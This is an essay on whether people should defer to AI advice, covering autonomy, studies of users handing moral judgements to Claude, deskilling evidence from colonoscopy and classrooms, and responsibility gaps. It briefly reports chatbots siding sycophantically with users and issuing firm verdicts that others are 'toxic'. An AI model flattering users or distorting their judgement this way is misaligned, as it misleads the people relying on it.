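In late 2024, a joke on the social network X described high school students who constantly ask Claude what to do and "live by the Claude and die by the Claude". Hundreds of people online played the role, and some made websites for it. *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude*, an essay from Cosmos Institute, which gives grants and fellowships to people building AI, takes the joke seriously because some philosophical arguments support deferring to AI much more than the students in the joke did.

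The essay sets out four such arguments before rejecting them. The first three are that people care more about one identifiable victim than about thousands of statistical ones, that their moral intuitions evolved for small tribes, and that they fail to coordinate on problems such as climate change. The fourth is that they are bad at satisfying even their own preferences: they eat and drink too much, and fall in and out of love. Only the fourth gives Joan much reason to let a system choose her job, since the others concern what people owe to strangers or what they can achieve together. Its defenders would say that if people are happier when algorithms help them choose, then wanting to choose for yourself is just another bias, in favor of the process over the result.

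Cosmos Institute replies that life is not an outcome. We develop by struggling with decisions and learning from our mistakes, so even perfect results would leave us undeveloped if someone else chose for us. This is persuasive about a sixteen-year-old boy, but much less so about Joan, who has been making decisions for decades and, by assumption, won't get worse at it. The essay's warning about a life in which every choice comes already solved is a good objection to deferring about everything, but a poor one to deferring about a job.

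The essay also claims that no gain elsewhere can compensate for losing authorship of your life, because the two belong to different categories of value. That would strongly support the third premise, but the same reasoning would rule out trades that seem reasonable. People often trade goods of different kinds. A father takes a dull job to pay for his son's treatment, and we don't think he is wrong to do so. We may be unable to say exactly how much money a little independence is worth and still be sure that it is worth less than a child's health.

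Better results can also give a person more choices later. Suppose the system tells Joan to stay until March, she defers, and the extra pension lets her stop work at sixty instead of sixty-four. By giving up one choice, she has gained four years in which she can decide how to spend every weekday. If what matters is that she directs her own life, she may direct more of it because she deferred. This seems to me a decisive objection to the third premise when a choice is mainly a means to other things. It fails only if Joan then asks the system how to spend each of those weekdays, because she would be handing over the choices she had gained.

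Cosmos Institute raises a harder problem when it asks how we could trust people's reports of satisfaction if AI systems also shape what they want. Joan might love her new job because years of the system's advice had taught her to care about what it was good at getting her. Each piece of advice would have been right by the goals she had at the time, but those goals would no longer be entirely her own.

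### A route home, a treatment and a marriage

That problem concerns only one part of autonomy. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) distinguish competence from authenticity. Competence means having the abilities you need to govern yourself, such as planning, imagination and self-control. Authenticity means that your decisions come from values and motives that are your own and that nobody has distorted. Buijsman and colleagues don't think every loss of autonomy is a problem. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided may be better off if she and the AI together write better code than she used to. They worry more about people losing control over their decisions and values.

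We have assumed that Joan's abilities don't fade, so she remains competent, though she may not be using those abilities. Any loss should therefore be mostly in authenticity, and the size of that loss varies a great deal between choices.

When a system picks Joan's route home from her father's house, it serves an aim that she already has. In *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy*, which discusses automated driving and route planning, Fossa (2024) writes that such delegation bypasses the user's judgement but also frees time and energy for things she cares about more. Automated driving could also widen her choice of where to live and work, and let people who can't drive get about. Joan might lose something if she preferred the slow road by the river, because her mother used to take it, and the system always chose the fastest route. But she can fix that by telling the system which road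 she prefers.

Suppose her father learns that he has a slow-growing cancer. An operation would probably give him three more years, but would leave him needing help to wash and dress. He was never competent to judge the surgery, so he gives up nothing by leaving that to someone else. He does give something up if he lets someone else decide how much those three years are worth to him. The system might have enough information about him to predict that he would refuse the operation after a month's thought. If he follows that prediction today, the decision fits his values perfectly, but he hasn't spent the month finding out what they are.

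Whether that is a loss seems to depend on him. Some patients want to think about how they will die, and others are relieved when a doctor offers to decide. He can also tell the system that he would rather live five years able to dress himself than eight years needing someone to dress him, and leave everything else to it. He would then keep nearly all of the control that matters.

Clara's decision whether to marry Tom is harder to divide. Suppose the system correctly predicts that they would be happy, and she accepts his proposal for that reason alone. When Tom asks what made her sure, she can only cite the prediction. He has reason to be hurt, even though the marriage will go well, because he wanted her to make up her own mind about him. Cosmos Institute argues that commitments to particular people lose their character when an outside system meets them for us. That seems right here, because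 Clara's own decision is part of what she gives Tom by agreeing to marry him.

Fossa notes that researchers increasingly criticise discussions of AI and autonomy as too individualistic and too Western. In many societies, parents have chosen their children's spouses, and plenty of those couples have been devoted to each other. But a woman who trusts her parents' choice may be acting on her own values, including loyalty to her family, and if she is free to refuse, she still makes the promise herself. Clara could similarly let a system introduce her to Tom and tell her whether he is in debt. The loss comes when she has no view of her own about whether to marry him.

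If the system, which is never wrong, predicted that Tom would become violent, Clara should leave him whether or not she could see it for herself. Choosing for herself is worth more than the difference between a happy marriage and a slightly happier one, but not more than her safety. The argument from autonomy therefore defeats the fourth premise for some choices about whom to love or what to live for, when none of the likely outcomes is disastrous. It has little force when Joan is choosing a route or her father is choosing a surgeon.

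### How often people hand over their values

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that people were giving such choices away in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain both worked at Anthropic when the paper came out. To protect users' privacy, the researchers used AI models to read the conversations. A small model filtered out those where the issue hardly arises, such as requests for technical help, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe".

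One of the ratings was for "value judgment distortion potential", meaning the user delegates moral judgements to the AI, so its values could override the user's. In a mild case, the user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion about values but makes the final decision. In a moderate case, the user regularly treats Claude as the arbiter of right and wrong. In a severe case, the user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude and may say that they trust only its ethical guidance.

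Anthropic's summary of the study puts severe cases at about 1 in 2,100 conversations, moderate ones at 1 in 210 and mild ones at 1 in 70. Together that is about 1 conversation in 50, and most of these cases were mild. Typically, the user asked something like "am I wrong?" and Claude gave a firm verdict, often on the character of someone else in the user's life, using words such as "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users seldom pushed back. Anthropic emphasises that Claude wasn't pressing its views on them and that they gave up their judgement voluntarily.

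Sharma and colleagues also rated whether Claude might distort users' beliefs, or take over actions that ought to reflect their values. At least one of the three risks was moderate or severe in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, or about 9.5 per cent according to a chart in Anthropic's summary. The figure was about 5 per cent for health, and under 1 per cent for education and career. So people seem to hand over the most in questions like marriage, where the argument from autonomy is strongest. The gap is partly due to how the risks were defined, since only decisions that involve values counted, and many conversations about education and career were presumably about essays and CVs.

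These rates count conversations, so they don't measure what share of people hand over their values. Someone who asks Claude for help with spreadsheets every day and asks once a month whether to leave her husband would barely affect them. The ratings are also rough. Opus 4.5 was within one step of the human rating more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four steps, and this measure counts "none" and "mild" as agreement. The results may not hold for other chatbots, which have different users and behave differently.

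The study gives stronger evidence that people hand over value judgements than that they lose anything by doing so. Sharma and colleagues say that deference is not disempowering in itself. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, or her value judgements and actions don't reflect her own values. If Joan's father followed a verdict that matched his values exactly, he would not count as disempowered, although Mill might still think he had missed something.

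The researchers looked for signs of actual harm and found none for value judgements, though they could have noticed it only if a user expressed regret in the same conversation. In about 1 conversation in 5,500, they found signs that users had taken actions that didn't reflect their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then wrote things like "it wasn't me". This sounds like the loss that the argument from autonomy describes, but many of those messages had also gone badly, and we can't tell whether the senders would have minded if the messages had worked.

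In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received approving ratings more often than average. Perhaps people don't notice what they are giving up until something goes wrong. Sharma and colleagues also allow that people may have a robust desire to defer. If so, some of them may be getting what they want, and a critic who tells them to decide for themselves would have to explain why their preference for deferring shouldn't count.

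## How relying on AI affects the ability to judge

So far we have assumed that Joan stays as good at making decisions however often she defers. If her judgement gets worse with disuse, her results will too, and researchers can measure that. This matters even to someone who sees no value in choosing for its own sake, because the chatbot won't always be available and won't always be right.

Deskilling is the loss of an ability that comes from letting a machine or another person do the work. Relying on them can also keep people from developing the ability in the first place. Joan learned to deal with difficult colleagues long before chatbots existed, but her godson Sam, who is nineteen, has taken every serious quarrel to a chatbot since he was fifteen. If both now handle quarrels badly on their own, Joan has lost a skill that Sam never learned. The evidence of harm is much stronger for people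 in Sam's position.

### The operator who has to take over

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained how people lose skills in automated factories and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who often has to take over when the automatic control fails. But an operator who only watches a machine gets no practice at running it. Experienced operators bring a process to a new target level with few adjustments, while novices overshoot and have to correct. After a long spell of watching, an expert may perform like a novice, even though he needs more skill than usual when he takes over because something has probably gone wrong.

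Asking the operator to watch more carefully doesn't help much. Even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. If managers make them keep a log, they can write the numbers down without noticing what they are. And if the firm installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, he is poorly equipped to judge when it is wrong, which is also Joan's difficulty with the chatbot.

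Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift or practice on a simulator. She thought the most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. She also worried that later operators would lack the skills that people watching the automated plants of her day had gained from running them by hand.

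Joan is seldom in the operator's position, because her questions can usually wait. If the chatbot is down when she wants to ask about her job, she can ask tomorrow. But suppose her father rings to say that he has fallen, feels fine and doesn't want a fuss. She has to judge from his voice whether to call an ambulance. If she has relied on a chatbot for two years to draft her messages to him and tell her when to worry, she may have had little practice at noticing when he says he is fine but isn't.

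### Doctors who already had the skill

The most direct evidence about lost skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to search the bowel for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark possible polyps on the screen. A standard measure of doctors' performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

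Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Late in 2021 the centres began using AI on some days but not others. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before this change, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after it.

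That is a large fall in a short time, but AI may not have caused it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the extra workload might be responsible, since the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382 (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the increase, which happened mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. Detection rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, as would be expected if those centres' rates that autumn had been unusually high by chance.

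With the AI on, the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3 per cent of examinations, compared with 28.4 per cent before the AI was introduced. The AI may have made up for only half of the skill they lost by using it, or they may have found fewer adenomas anyway because the patients or the pace of work had changed. The difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no loss of skill. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. They followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards.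 For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. After allowing for differences between patients, the researchers found no detectable difference between either group's first and final rates.

Pedersen and colleagues note that they tested doctors after taking the AI away, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so the loss may be temporary. A simpler possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the AI enough to lose any skill, since they found no more polyps with it than without. The less experienced doctors did find more with it, but they were still learning, and ordinary progress could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

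In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) also found no decline in doctors' detection without AI over three years. Their centre had AI in half of its examination rooms, so its doctors apparently kept using AI while the researchers measured their unaided work, as in Poland. Doctors could have improved for other reasons over those three years, but the result still counts against the idea that skills always decline while people are using AI.

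Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on AI in diagnosis and concluded that the evidence of harm from relying on it doesn't show how large or lasting the effects are. For loss of skill, Sánchez relied on the Polish study, and the other two studies give more reason to be cautious about the size and duration of that loss. All three also measure something much narrower than judgement. None of them would detect that a doctor had become worse at deciding what to tell a frightened patient, which could happen even if the doctor stayed good at spotting polyps.

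### Pupils and programmers who were still learning

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied people who had not yet learned the skill. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they divided nearly 1,000 high-school maths pupils in Turkey into three groups. During practice sessions, one group had a chatbot much like the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT. Another had a version, designed with input from teachers, that gave hints instead of answers. The third had only the usual resources, such as textbooks.

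Pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those with no chatbot, but scored 17 per cent lower on a test taken without it, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. Those with the hint-giving tutor solved 127 per cent more practice problems and showed no detectable loss on the test. Bastani and colleagues think the first group used the chatbot as a "crutch". PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that those pupils also misjudged how much they had learned. Sam may likewise misjudge whether he is learning to handle quarrels.

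*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found similar results in programming. It compared 29 students who wrote code with ChatGPT and 26 who wrote it without. Immediately afterwards, 85 per cent of those without ChatGPT could accurately recall a line of the code they had handed in, compared with 48 per cent of those with it. Two days later, 41 per cent of the ChatGPT group could not recall any line, compared with 4 per cent of the others. The trial was small, and remembering a line of code does not show that a student can write a new one. The students without ChatGPT also spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, so the extra time may explain some of their advantage.

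Experienced people can also learn less when AI helps them with a task that is new to them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which professional software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. Those who had AI help scored 17 per cent lower on a later quiz and didn't finish significantly faster.

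But Fan also cites trials in which AI helped. Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 participants access to an AI assistant and later tested everyone without it. Those who had used the assistant did better, by enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 61st, and most of the gain remained a week later. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved on most measures by nearly one standard deviation, enough to move an average person to about the 84th percentile.

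Fan suggests that the results depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking. This is plausible, but most studies have assigned people a type of AI help without controlling how they used it. In Contractor and Reyes's study, people who asked the assistant for explanations did best, and those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it, but those who asked for explanations may have been keener learners. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, against 3.86 for people who had never asked, but those who asked may have been finding the puzzles harder to begin with. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, tracked 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025, who also chose for themselves how to use AI. Signs of reliance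 on AI predicted smaller gains in skill among those who seemed to use it in place of practice, but not among those who seemed to use it alongside practice.

If the explanation is right, how Sam uses the chatbot matters a lot. When he pastes in his flatmate's angry message and sends whatever reply the chatbot drafts, he is much like the pupils who copied answers. He is more like the people who practised empathy if he writes the reply himself and asks the chatbot what his flatmate might resent in it.

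### Turn-by-turn directions

Mike Caulfield, who studies how people judge what they read online, has compared chatbots with turn-by-turn navigation. A driver who follows spoken directions reaches her destination, but may make the same trip twenty times without being able to draw the route. With a paper map, she would have had to work out where she was and would have learned the town by doing so. Marcin Romańczyk made the same comparison when he discussed the Polish colonoscopy results with MedPage Today (2025). His team calls those results "the Google Maps effect".

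The comparison also suggests a better way to ask for advice. Most navigation apps will show the whole route, with alternatives, before the driver sets off. Similarly, instead of asking only whether to leave, Joan can ask the chatbot what her decision depends on and which facts would change its answer, and then decide for herself.

The comparison with driving directions is less apt when the advice is wrong. A driver soon notices if the road ends at a river, but someone who follows a chatbot's advice in a quarrel with her sister may never find out that there was an easier way to handle it. She can therefore lose the ability to find such a way herself without noticing the loss.

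### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2015 that people could lose moral skills in a similar way. She starts from Aristotle's idea that we learn to see what to do in a situation by acting in many like it. If machines act in our place, we lose that practice. Vallor calls the result moral deskilling, and her examples include automated weapons and robots that care for people. Joan would probably learn patience by helping her father get dressed, and would have less chance to learn it if a robot did the job. But Vallor doesn't think decline is inevitable, and she allows that technology could also improve people's moral skills.

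Nobody seems to have measured moral deskilling. Researchers would have to test people's unaided moral judgement, let some of them rely on AI for months, and then test everyone again. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which people left moral judgements to Claude, but they didn't test whether those people became worse at making them. Cheng and colleagues found that people were less willing to apologise after talking to a sycophantic chatbot than to a non-sycophantic one, but a difference in attitude after a single conversation doesn't show that they lost an ability. The empathy trial comes closest, and its participants improved, though responding kindly is only part of moral skill.

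Moral judgment is hard to measure partly because people don't agree on the right answers to moral questions. An adenoma is either there or it isn't, but thoughtful people could disagree about whether Joan's father should move in with her. Researchers could still measure some of the skill by giving people a long, untidy account of a family quarrel and counting how many of the important facts they noticed before anyone pointed them out. Someone who had stopped noticing that the old man never speaks when his daughter is in the room would have lost some of that skill, whatever the right answer to the quarrel was.

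### How much practice is worth

Deferring might be worth it even if it weakens Joan's judgement, because practising means making some decisions less well than the system would. Suppose she makes 1,000 decisions about her father's care over several years. A system that is right 90 per cent of the time is available for 900 of them. She has to make the other 100 alone, because she has no signal or her father needs an answer at once. She gets 80 per cent of those right if she is in practice and 60 per cent if she isn't.

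If she defers whenever she can, the system gets 810 of its 900 right and she gets 60 of her 100, for a total of 870, or 87.0 per cent. Suppose instead that she decides one in five of the 900 herself, and that this is enough to keep her in practice. She gets 144 of those 180 right, the system gets 648 of the remaining 720, and she gets 80 of the 100 she must decide alone. The total rises to 872, or 87.2 per cent, because she loses 18 right answers on the cases she takes from the system but gains 20 on the cases she must decide alone.

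That difference is too small to matter, and it would disappear if she needed slightly more practice. If she had to practice on one decision in four, she would lose 22.5 right answers to gain 20. None of the studies above tested how much practice it takes to keep a skill, so the share she needs could easily be above or below the break-even point.

The answer changes if mistakes do more harm in the decisions she makes alone, as they might well when her father has fallen. Suppose each of those mistakes does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one. If she always defers, the system makes 90 ordinary mistakes and she makes 40 serious ones, which together do as much harm as 490 ordinary mistakes. If she practises, she and the system make 108 ordinary mistakes and she makes 20 serious ones, for a total of 308. Practising now prevents more than a third of the harm, even though the number of mistakes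 falls only from 130 to 128.

A more dependable system weakens the case for practice. If it were available for 980 of the 1,000 decisions and Joan made one in five of those herself, she would lose about 20 right answers through practice and gain only 4 in the 20 decisions she had to make without the system. Practice would then be worthwhile only if mistakes in those 20 decisions were at least about five times as harmful as ordinary ones. That is unlikely when Joan is deciding what to cook for her father, but the difference may be far greater in a power station, which is why Bainbridge could reasonably want more training for the operators of the most successful systems.

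Joan may also be able to practise without accepting worse decisions, by writing down her own answer before looking at the system's and then following the system's. If that kept her in practice, she would get 890 decisions right, more than under either of the other plans, and it would take only extra time. But she might not try very hard, knowing that a better answer was coming. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment on breast cancer screening in which doctors got worse at detecting cancer when they expected AI support. She would also be learning from the system's answers, including the wrong ones, so she should check her own against what happened whenever she can.

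### Skills that people can let go

Someone might reply that people often give up skills and are usually better off for it. Many adults can no longer do long division, and they have spent the time they saved on other things. If chatbots replace judgement the way calculators replaced arithmetic, it isn't obvious why anyone should mind.

Arithmetic is unusually safe to neglect, though. Calculators hardly ever make mistakes, nearly everyone carries one, and most sums can wait until the battery is charged. An adult who has forgotten long division can relearn it in an afternoon. Even so, people need enough arithmetic to notice that two coffees can't cost £84. Similarly, Joan can forget how to calculate a pension, but she should still be able to notice that the chatbot has assumed the wrong retirement age. Without some skill of her own, she can't tell when to override a system that is usually right.

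She also has more reason to keep a skill if she may need it urgently, as with her father's telephone call, or if it would take years to recover. Reading people is probably a skill of that kind. Even if most people can safely lose certain skills, somebody has to keep them to check the machines. A hospital can manage with a few doctors who are out of practice at spotting polyps, but not if every new doctor has learned only to look where the AI points.

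Deciding about her job by herself would do little to improve Joan's judgement, because she makes such a choice about once a decade and takes years to find out how it went. She gets much more practice from small decisions, such as how to answer a curt email or whether to believe her father when he says he has eaten, because she makes them every day and often knows by evening whether she was right. Choosing for herself seemed to matter least in these decisions, but if she wants to stay in practice, she should make most of them herself, even if the chatbot would have written a better email.

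## Who answers when the advice is wrong

Even if Joan keeps up her own judgement, some of the decisions she leaves to a chatbot will turn out badly. The fifth premise of the argument for deferring is that someone will answer for those errors. But "answer for" has several meanings, and the premise could be true on one and false on another.

If Peter scrapes a parked van while reading a text message, he deserves blame, he owes the owner an explanation, and he or his insurer has to pay. But blame, explanation and payment don't always go together. If he scraped the van while swerving to avoid a child, he still owes an explanation, but a good one clears him of blame. If he was delivering parcels at the time, his employer may have to pay even though nobody else at the firm did anything wrong. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era* (2022) describes an answerable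 person as one whom others can rightly ask to explain her conduct. Whether they should also blame her depends on her explanation.

Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) reports that a European Commission study of driverless vehicles makes a similar division. After a machine causes harm, there may be nobody to blame, nobody to give a public account, or nobody to pay. Joan won't always care about these equally. If the chatbot gets her pension date wrong and she loses £6,000, she mostly wants the money back. If she follows its advice about her father's falls and he breaks a hip, her sister will want an explanation of why she listened to it, which compensation wouldn't provide.

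### Machines that learn for themselves

Philosophers say there is a responsibility gap when no person can fairly be blamed for a harm because a machine made the decision that caused it. The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts with how we normally assign responsibility for machines. If a man burns his house down with an ordinary candle, he is responsible because he knew what candles do, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

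Matthias thinks this breaks down when machines learn. He imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to the traffic in the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can fairly say that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. It also had to make some mistakes, because it learns by trial and error. The argument runs roughly as follows:

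1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over it.
2. Machines that learn as they work change their own rules, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control everything they do.
3. So it would be unfair to hold the maker or the operator responsible for some of the harm these machines cause.
4. The machine can't be responsible either.
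5. People won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
6. So there will be some harms for which nobody can fairly answer.

Matthias leaves the fourth premise mostly unstated, but Danaher includes it when he restates the problem.

The second premise fits chatbots only partly. A company usually trains a model, releases it, and leaves it largely unchanged until the next version, so the company can test the same model that people will use. But it can't predict every reply. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot advised a participant asking about a dangerous headache to lie down in a dark room. No engineer chose that reply, and probably none could have predicted it.

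### Blaming the developer or the user

A developer can foresee how often a system will go wrong without knowing when. Matthias dismisses this point in a footnote, because a statistic about how well most lifts perform doesn't guarantee that a particular lift won't fail. This dismissal seems hasty. A firm that knows one in 10,000 of its brakes will fail can't know which driver will crash, but we would still blame the firm if it could have fixed the brakes cheaply and didn't.

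The same goes for chatbots. In the UK AI Security Institute's trial, just under 1 per cent of participants would have received a potentially harmful message without the researchers' filter. At that rate, about 9,600 of a million similar users would receive one. A company that knew this and could have added a filter would be responsible for not adding it. According to another Oxford Uehiro Centre article, on autonomous weapons, there is no gap in responsibility when people knowingly deploy a weapon that will commit war crimes. Developers also know by now that chatbots tend to take their users' side, so they can't plausibly claim to be surprised if one encourages a man to cut off his brother.

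But even if a developer tests its model carefully, publishes the error rate and fixes what it can, a rare bad reply might still hurt someone. I doubt anyone at the company would then deserve blame. Matthias's gap therefore seems real but smaller than he suggests, and it isn't new. He mentions a technician who loses a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a long signal delay. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the cost through taxes and insurance, as it does with other accidents.

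The user is the other obvious person to hold responsible. Matthias says that people accept responsibility for a machine when they operate it according to its manual, because they know from the manual what the machine will do. Joan has no such manual. She may have seen a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes, but it applies equally to a wrong pension date and a fatal dose of medicine, so she learns little from it about the risk she is taking. Even if she knowingly accepts a risk to herself, she hasn't accepted it for her father.

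The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci holds that people who delegate a decision lose none of their responsibility for the result. As Danaher presents the argument, hospital managers who let a machine divide a budget are as responsible for the division as if they had made it themselves. Danaher replies that the managers may deserve one verdict on the choice to delegate and another on the division that followed, much as people can be right to appoint an arbitrator who then rules badly. I think Danaher is right about blame, but Di Nucci is right that delegating doesn't free the managers of responsibility. They still owe patients an explanation of why they trusted the machine.

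*Diffused responsibility*, on AI in medicine, describes a harder case in which a doctor disagrees with a system's recommendation but follows it because it has always been right before, and the patient suffers serious harm. Is it fair to hold only the doctor accountable? Even when the chatbot was a much better judge than Joan, it was wrong in about a fifth of their disagreements. A doctor who relies on a system like that will sometimes harm a patient by doing what she had most reason to do. She should explain her decision, and the patient may be entitled to compensation, but she doesn't deserve blame unless she knew something about this patient that the system had missed.

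Not everyone accepts that there is a gap. Danaher reports Daniel Tigard's argument that it is a mistake to demand that someone be blamed when neither a person nor a machine is a fitting target. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls Matthias a fatalist for thinking the gap can't be closed, and contrasts him with "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) finds no consensus on any solution to the moral problem. Tigard seems right about blame, but his argument doesn't help someone who has lost £6,000.

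### Danaher's welcome gaps

Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are good. His argument is about what he calls tragic choices, in which meeting one obligation means failing another. For example, a doctor who can save only one of two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50, will fail someone she had a duty to help whichever she chooses.

Some people cope with such choices by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict, while others decide and live with the guilt. They can also pass the choice to someone else, but then that person has to live with it. A machine could make the choice without suffering, at least with present technology. But this relieves the doctor only if people don't still hold her responsible.

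Danaher would hand over tragic choices only to a reliable system that takes the conflicting considerations into account, and only after open discussion. He worries that people who delegate too much will lose some of their moral agency. He also suggests that public insurance funds could compensate people unexpectedly harmed by the machine's decisions. So even with a responsibility gap that he welcomes, people would still get an explanation of why the machine was used, and possibly compensation.

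The argument also covers fewer cases than it might seem to. A wrong pension date is a mistake, not a tragic choice. Whether Joan's father should move in may well be a tragic choice, and letting a system decide could spare her some guilt. But her father might reasonably want her to find the decision hard.

In a hospital, someone also has to decide how a machine should compare an 80-year-old with a 50-year-old, or accept whatever comparison it has learned. Danaher considers the related objection that machines make these trade-offs harder to ignore. I think whoever sets the rule has made the tragic choice in advance, for thousands of patients at once. They may not deserve blame, but they shouldn't be able to say that the machine decided.

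Danaher discusses a real example of that excuse. Facebook's system let advertisers target antisemitic groups. The company promised to change its practices, but when people asked who was responsible, it pointed to the system's complexity. Rubel and colleagues accuse Facebook of "agency laundering", or hiding its own responsibility behind a machine. Choosing which adverts to sell isn't a tragic choice, so Facebook can't use Danaher's argument as a defence.

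### Blaming the nearest person

Companies can also escape blame when it falls on someone else. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people blame an operator for the failure of an automated system she barely controlled. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the system.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the relevant tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but plant managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a pipe whose blockage started the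 accident, and workers had tested valves in a way that saved management time and money.

Elish complains that people blamed the operators for much more than they controlled, and so paid less attention to the designers, managers and regulators. She doesn't claim that the operators were blameless, since they did turn off the pumps.

Joan's position differs somewhat from that of Bainbridge's operators, because she chooses whether to ask the chatbot and can usually take a few days to check what it says. Dr Mehta's is much closer to theirs if her hospital buys a system, tells staff to use it, and gives her ten minutes at four in the morning to approve what it recommends. Her signature makes it look as if a doctor decided, but like the operators, she is poorly placed to catch the system's mistakes. If the hospital then blames her for missing one, the fifth premise is true in the sense that someone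 has answered for the error, but the hospital has blamed the wrong person.

### Blaming the chatbot

People may also blame the machine. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* notes that AI can be a convenient target because wrongful blame doesn't harm it as it would a person. The paper cites evidence that people blame AI when doing so serves their interests. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, warns that treating AI as a moral agent helps the companies that build it dodge responsibility.

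Philosophers have drawn four conditions for responsibility from Aristotle's account of when people deserve blame. A responsible agent must start and control the action, act freely, know the relevant circumstances, and be able to weigh the moral importance of what it does. An AI moral adviser arguably fails all four. Joan sets its purpose and decides whether to act on its advice. Its makers and training data determine what it can recommend. Its information about her father comes mostly from her, and it has no life of its own from which to learn what matters.

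Some of these points are weaker than others. A human counsellor also depends on what Joan tells her, and nobody thinks this excuses every bad recommendation the counsellor makes. The first condition would be harder to apply if Joan gave the chatbot her email password and it resigned on her behalf. But we shouldn't blame the chatbot if it fails even one condition, and refusing to speak to it again wouldn't punish anyone.

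A user who acts on an AI's advice doesn't necessarily bear full responsibility for doing so, though some philosophers conclude that they must. The developer may be responsible too, and Aristotle's conditions for responsibility can excuse the user. He excuses a man who gives a friend a drink he couldn't have known was poisoned, provided the man regrets it. If a chatbot confidently tells Joan that two of her father's medicines are safe together, and she has no reason to doubt it, she may be in the same position. She has less of an excuse if the packet warns against the combination and she doesn't read it, because she could easily have known.

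### A worse driver with insurance

If accountability matters, perhaps Joan should sometimes choose a worse adviser who can be held to account. Suppose her father needs regular lifts to hospital, and two neighbours offer. In 10,000 journeys, Colin would have four crashes that injured his passenger, and Maya would have two. Colin has insurance, and her father could sue him. Maya has no insurance and no money. (British law wouldn't let her drive without insurance, but we can ignore that here.)

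Suppose each crash would do her father £50,000 worth of harm, and Colin's insurance would cover £30,000 of it. Colin's four crashes would then leave £80,000 in uncompensated harm, while Maya's two would leave £100,000. Her father would be slightly better off with Colin, even though Colin is the worse driver. If the insurance covered less than half of the harm, he would be better off with Maya. No payment can make up for being killed, so if he is mainly worried about dying, he should choose Maya, as long as her fatal crashes are also rarer.

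This calculation counts only her father's losses. Insurance moves a loss to someone else without removing it, so Colin's crashes do £200,000 of harm in total and Maya's do £100,000. The best outcome overall would be for Maya to drive and for somebody to insure her. That is a good reason to make developers of better systems pay for their errors, but not to keep using worse ones.

The same reasoning applies to advice. Suppose a pension adviser makes a £5,000 mistake for 4 clients in 100, and a chatbot makes the same mistake for 2. The average loss is £200 with the adviser and £100 with the chatbot. If the adviser's insurer repays three quarters of each loss, his clients' average loss falls to £50. He is then the better choice only if he charges less than £50 more than the chatbot, which is unlikely.

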